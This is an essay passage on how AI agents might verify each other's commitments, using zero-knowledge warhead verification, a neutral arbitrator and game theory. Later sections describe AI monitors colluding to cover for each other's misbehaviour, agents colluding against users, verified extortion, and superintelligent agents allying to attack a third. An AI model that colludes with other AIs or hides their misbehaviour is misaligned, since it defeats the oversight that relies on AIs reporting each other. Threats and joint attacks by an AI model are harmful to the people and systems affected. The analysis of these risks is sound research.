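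Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a version that uses neutrons. The owner of the warheads preloads the detectors with a negative of a warhead's image, and the inspector decides which detectors go behind which warhead. After the neutrons pass through a real warhead, every detector shows the same total, as if no warhead had been there.

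The researchers tested this on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. A matching pattern gave a flat result. They clearly detected three of four altered patterns. The fourth, which had aluminium in place of one steel cube, was close enough to the original that they recommended a stricter or repeated test.

A cheating owner might replace every warhead except the one the inspector knows to be real, and prepare fake detectors to match. With ten items, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector puts the one honest detector set behind the real warhead, so that everything matches. If a mismatch goes unnoticed 10% of the time, the owner escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. That would be low enough to deter defection in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Three independent rounds would reduce it to 0.7%, which is also below the limits of 2% and 1.8% calculated above. It would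 still exceed the 0.2% limit that applies when half of all agents are defectors.

However, somebody first has to find a warhead that is definitely real, perhaps by taking one from a missile that the inspector chooses. AI agents have a similar problem. A can easily prove that a thousand machines hold copies of one program, but B still needs a reason to trust that program. A could prove, without revealing the code, that the program keeps the truce, but A must first find a proof itself, which may be impossible if the program is a large neural network.

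Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the answer to the question being asked. If B can keep asking whether A would accept a given share of the $100, it can find A's limit to the nearest dollar in at most seven questions by halving the range each time. A should therefore agree to the list of questions in advance and refuse any that would help B bargain.

### A neutral arbitrator

If A can't prove anything about itself, the two agents might build a third system to judge them. Leskelä describes an arbitrator with far more computing power than either agent and no goals of its own. It would study both agents and report only whether each would keep its commitments. Since it wouldn't punish anybody, agents that disagreed about what the rules should be might still accept it. Both agents would watch it being built so that neither could secretly bias it.

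The arbitrator could see all of A's secrets without B learning any of them. It could look for signs of deception in A's history as well as in its code. It could also judge goals that can't be verified by proof because nobody knows how to write them down as a formula.

An arbitrator clever enough to judge A and B may be too complicated for them to check. By watching it being built, they might rule out deliberate sabotage by a rival, but not a mistake they both missed. They could limit leaks by sealing the arbitrator off and letting it output only a single yes or no, but one wrong "yes" could be enough to destroy B. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents did.

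That growth is part of why Leskelä doubts that the benefits would justify the resources required. Agents might need the arbitrator only for a short, unstable period, until they had made their most important commitments. Building one is also easier to justify if the alternative is war, which might destroy more resources than even a very resource-intensive arbitrator would use.

### Threats and collusion

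Anything that helps B trust A's promises can also help B believe A's threats. Suppose A demands 5 from B and threatens an attack in which B would lose 10 and A would lose 1. B can normally ignore the threat, because attacking would leave A worse off. But if B verifies that A's program will attack unless B pays, B does better to pay. B could protect itself by committing never to pay, but if each commits before seeing the other's commitment, A attacks and both lose. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that full transparency can create equilibria much worse for some or all agents than any in the original game.

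B might do best to let others know that it never examines threats, because complicated threats are hard to verify without the target's help. But Leskelä notes that B can understand some crude devices without studying them, such as a bomb that goes off automatically. Such devices are better suited to destroying things than to carrying out a detailed trade agreement.

An arbitrator could refuse to certify extortion, as Leskelä suggests, but it would have to define what counts as extortion. Programs that cooperate with each other also rely on punishment, because each defects if the other does. It seems reasonable to allow a threat to stop cooperating and forbid a threat to start a war, but many cases would fall in between, such as a threat to cut off something the other side can't survive without.

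Verified cooperation can also harm people outside the deal. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have one AI watch another or argue against it, and depend on each being willing to expose the other's misbehaviour. If each AI gains by reporting the other but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means covering for each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat the cooperation in their simulations as a model of collusion, which makes it worrying that so little transparency was enough to produce it. They suggest that developers should control how much such systems can learn about one another. Kundu and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents that know they are alike may collude against their users.

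Superintelligent agents that can verify each other could join forces against one they can't verify. Suppose A and B have similar designs and can easily verify each other, while C is too different for either to check. A might have left C alone for fear that B would attack while A's forces were busy. Once A and B can verify each other's commitments, they can agree to attack C together and share what it owns.
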